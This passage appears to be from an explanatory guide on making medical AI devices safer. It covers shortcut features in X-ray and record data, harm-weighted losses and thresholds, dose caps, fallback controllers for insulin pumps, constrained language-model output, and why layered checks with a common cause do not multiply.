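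Chest drains are another well-known shortcut. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on the drain will flag patients who have already been treated and miss those who still need treatment. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUROC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. In the paper's own test of MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and the text of reports, the figures were 0.840 and 0.812.

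The smaller gap is encouraging but weak evidence that newer models avoid relying on the drain. Software generated the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and three of the five images Pedersen and colleagues inspected showed a drain despite a "no drain" label. Another dataset in the study contained a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

#### Shortcuts in medical records

Tabular data has shortcuts too, often inputs that result from the diagnosis. The full heart attack survey included questions about previous heart disease and chest scans, which doctors often order after a heart attack. All ten of Bin Tareaf and colleagues' models had an AUROC of about 0.89 with both questions and about 0.05 lower without them. That drop was more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models, so the choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model.

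A manufacturer can check whether each input will be available, and mean the same thing, when the device is used. For the insulin adviser, a record that a nurse ordered glucose tablets would predict low blood sugar very well, but only because the nurse had already noticed it.

### Training objectives that reflect harm

Training adjusts a model to minimise a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the usual losses measure the distance between the prediction and the truth, not the injury that results. They also note that the seriousness of an error can depend on whose perspective the objective reflects. A hospital that pays for unnecessary scans and a patient with an undetected bleed would weight false alarms and missed bleeds differently.

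#### Weighting the two kinds of error

For a yes-or-no prediction, the developer can give a missed case the cost C_M and a false alarm the cost C_F. The weighted loss over n training cases is

Loss = −(1/n) Σ [ C_M · y log p + C_F · (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

where y is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not, and p is the model's predicted probability. With C_M = 20 and C_F = 4, a confident "no" for a patient with a bleed is penalised five times as heavily as an equally confident "yes" for a patient without one.

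The same costs determine the decision threshold. With q again the true probability of a bleed, flagging the scan is better when qC_M > (1 − q)C_F, which gives

q > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a missed case is weighted 20 and a false alarm 4, the software should flag any scan with a probability of disease above 4/24, or 16.7%. This threshold applies when the device must choose one answer. The limits change if it can also refer a case.

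Using both methods together counts the costs twice. A model trained with the weighted loss learns an inflated probability:

p = C_M q / (C_M q + C_F (1 − q))

A scan with a true probability of 16.7% gets a score of 50%, so the right threshold for this model is 50%. If the developer weights the loss and also lowers the threshold to 16.7%, the software will flag scans with a true probability as low as 3.8%, and radiologists will have many more false alarms than the harm of missed cases justifies.

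The distortion can be large. Bin Tareaf and colleagues gave extra weight to the rare heart attack cases when training eight of their models, and the predicted probabilities were wrong by 23 to 29 percentage points on average. When they retrained two of the models without weights, the average error was 0.3 points or less. Recalibrating the weighted models' scores also fixed the problem without changing how well the models ranked patients. A developer who needs trustworthy probabilities can therefore train without weights and account for the harm of each type of error when setting the decision threshold. Weights are more useful when a model is too simple to fit every case well and has to be accurate where errors do the most harm.

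#### Asymmetric losses for doses

A dose can be wrong by a little or a lot, so the cost should depend on the size of the error. Let a be the cost of each unit too many and b the cost of each unit too few. Adding one more unit costs a if the patient's need is already met and saves b if it isn't. The expected loss is lowest when these balance:

a · P(need < dose) = b · P(need > dose)

which means that the share of similar patients who need less than the dose should be b/(a + b). If each excess unit is nine times as harmful as each missing one, the model should aim at the 10th percentile. For patients whose needs are spread evenly between 10 and 20 units, it recommends 11 units instead of 15.

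This model overdoses fewer patients, but it gives 90% of patients less than they need, so their blood sugar will run higher. The weights in the objective determine how much harm shifts from one group to the other. A more accurate model could reduce both overdoses and underdoses, because it would narrow the 10-to-20 range.

#### Training for the worst-off group

Average loss can hide poor results in a small group. Worst-group training instead chooses the model h that minimises the highest loss in any group:

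min over h of max over g of (average loss of h in group g)

Suppose one model makes errors in 2% of 900 younger patients and 20% of 100 older ones, and another makes errors in 4% and 8%. Ordinary training would produce the first model because it makes fewer errors in total (38 compared with 44), while worst-group training would produce the second because it makes fewer errors in older patients. A milder alternative, described by Varshney and Alemzadeh, only requires the expected harm in a protected group to be at most 5/4 of that in everyone else.

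Results for worst-group training have been mixed. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that it didn't work by itself on large networks. Such a network can fit nearly every training example, so its training loss is close to zero in all groups and training has nothing left to improve. The network can still do badly on new patients from the small group. Preventing it from fitting so closely raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on the tasks tested, none of which were medical. For chest X-rays, *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that methods aimed at the worst group did no better than balancing the training data.

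Changing a model after it is built may be enough to reduce a gap in detection between groups. With one threshold for everyone, the additive model in the heart attack survey detected 89.0% of past heart attacks in men but only 75.4% in women. Separate thresholds, reweighted training data and edits to the model's curves each reduced the gap from about 13 percentage points to about one. Deleting sex from the model left a gap of four points, because other answers carried much of the same information. Narrowing the gap in detection also widened the difference between men and women in how often a flag was correct, from 3.8 to 7.0 points.

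All these methods need group labels and enough patients in each group. None helps a group that nobody thought to record.

### Limits outside the model

A better model still makes errors, and a limit on its output can contain them without any knowledge of how the model works.

#### Dose caps and restricted outputs

When the model calculates a dose above a cap, the software can either reduce the dose to the cap or discard it and refer the patient to a clinician. Reducing the dose can be dangerous. If a patient needs 4 units and a faulty weight leads the model to calculate 200, a nurse would probably question the dose, but a cap of 20 units would turn it into a believable one that is still five times too high.

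The hypothetical adviser's 400 large doses a month include 40 of its 50 dangerous overdoses. If the software discards all 400 and clinicians calculate those doses correctly, 10 overdoses remain and two patients are harmed instead of 10. However, clinicians must also calculate the 360 large doses that the model got right. A cap based on body weight and kidney function would discard fewer correct doses, but it would depend on the same records as the model.

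Restricting a device's outputs goes further by making some errors impossible. If the device can show only "give the usual dose", "give half" or "call the doctor", no model failure can produce a tenfold overdose relative to what a clinician has already prescribed. The restriction also removes fine dose adjustment, which may be the reason the hospital bought the device.

#### A simple controller in reserve

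A device that acts without human approval needs a backup in case its main controller fails. Engineers often pair a complex controller with a simple one that they can verify thoroughly. A monitor checks each action the complex controller proposes and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the system.

Automated insulin delivery works partly in this way. A glucose sensor sends its readings to a controller, which raises, lowers or suspends the background flow of insulin from a pump. In the common "hybrid" version, the user still enters meals. If the readings stop, the pump can return to a background rate that the user and clinician set in advance. Most of these controllers use methods from control engineering and don't learn from large datasets, but the arrangement would work equally well with a trained model.

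The difficulty with insulin is that nobody can take it back after the pump has delivered it, so the monitor has to look ahead. In a simplified version, let G be the current glucose, s the amount by which one unit lowers it, and A the number of units still active from earlier doses. To keep glucose at 80 mg/dL or above, the next dose can be no more than

(G − 80) / s − A

With a glucose (G) of 140, a fall (s) of 40 per unit of insulin and one unit still active (A), the limit is 60/40 − 1 = 0.5 units. If the main controller outputs a dose of two units, the monitor blocks it. A tester can check this formula exhaustively, whatever the main controller does. But the limit depends on G, s and A being right, and s changes with exercise and illness.

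*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown et al., 2019) randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to automated insulin delivery or to a sensor and pump they controlled themselves. The share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with automation and stayed at 59% without it. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The trial tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how much its output limits contributed.

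If a system switches back to manual mode too often, users can lose the benefit of automation. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal et al., 2019) reports that about a third of 79 users stopped using the automatic mode within a year, most often because of sensor problems.

The FDA's 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically. It recommends that manufacturers consider faulty sensors and differences between patients, and define a fallback mode and the conditions for entering it. It also addresses the risk that the people who must take over may have become complacent, lost track of the patient's condition or fallen out of practice. A preset insulin rate is a better immediate fallback than an alarm alone because it doesn't depend on anyone's skill in the first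 minutes.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes using AI inside a safety function from using a conventional safety function to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. The glucose monitor above is an example of the second. The report describes this kind of supervision, in which a non-AI component keeps the system within safe limits, as well as redundancy and switching to a backup. It gives guidance rather than requirements and covers equipment in general, so a manufacturer would still need evidence that a particular glucose limit is safe for patients.

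### Limits for generative devices

A language model can produce any text, so restricting its output removes more possible errors than restricting a classifier's would. The software can block every word or symbol that would break a fixed format, such as a form with one number for the dose and one of three permitted actions. OpenAI reported in August 2024 that a model constrained in this way followed complex formats in 100% of its tests, while an older model without the constraint did so in less than 40%.

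Those figures measure whether the answer has the right format, not whether it is correct. "60 units" fits the format as well as "6 units" does. As with input forms, the main benefit is that ordinary checks work again. A program can compare a number in a known field with a cap, but it can't reliably find every dose in a paragraph.

Another approach is to have the model answer from trusted documents. The software searches a library of them, gives the relevant passages to the model and asks it to cite them in its answer. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) tested whether cited sources supported models' answers to medical questions. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support and nearly half of the answers weren't fully supported. Newer models may do better, and citing accurately from a closed library of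 guidelines is easier than from the open web. But the study shows that a citation doesn't guarantee that the source supports the answer, and a citation may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

A stricter design shows only passages copied word for word from approved documents, and a program confirms that they match. The device then can't invent a dose. The remaining hazard is that it selects the wrong passage, such as one for adults when the patient is a child.

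### Why layers don't simply multiply

Manufacturers usually combine several of these measures, but multiplying their failure rates gives the combined rate only if the measures fail independently. If three independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous errors, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% get past all three. In the insulin example, that would reduce overdoses from 50 a month to one every 20 months.

The multiplication fails when one cause defeats several checks. In the pump example, suppose the sensor reads 200 mg/dL when the patient's true glucose is 140. The main controller calculates a dose of two units, and the monitor's limit is (200 − 80)/40 − 1 = 2 units, so the dose passes. With the unit already active, the patient's glucose could fall to 20 mg/dL, low enough to cause a coma. A third check that used the same sensor would also pass the dose.

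Let β be the share of errors that defeat every check through a common cause, and m the share of the other errors that each of k checks misses independently. The share that gets through is

β + (1 − β) mᵏ

With β = 5%, m = 10% and k = 3, it is 5% + 95% × 0.1%, or about 5.1%, roughly 50 times the 0.1% for independent checks.

| Overdoses per month (invented figures) | Reach patients | Patients harmed |
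|---|---|---|
| No checks | 50 | 10 |
| Three independent checks | 0.05 | One every 8 years |
| Three checks, 5% common cause | 2.5 | One every 2 months |
| Four checks, 5% common cause | 2.5 | One every 2 months |
| Three checks, 1% common cause | 0.5 | One every 9 months |

The fourth check prevents almost no additional injuries, while reducing the common cause from 5% to 1% prevents about four-fifths of the remaining injuries. A separate glucose meter would therefore prevent more injuries than another piece of software that reads the same sensor.

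A second model may make much the same predictions as the first, even if it uses a different method. In the heart attack survey, the additive model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with those of the tree-based models and 0.83 with those of the pre-trained models. A tree-based model would therefore be a poor check on the additive one, since it would probably miss the same patients.

The manufacturer has to test the checks together, because testing each one separately doesn't show whether they miss the same errors. If three checks each miss 10% of errors, anywhere from zero to 10% of errors could get past all three. The manufacturer can measure this by feeding in faults such as a drifting sensor, a weight in the wrong unit or an outdated kidney result, and counting the dangerous doses that get past every check.
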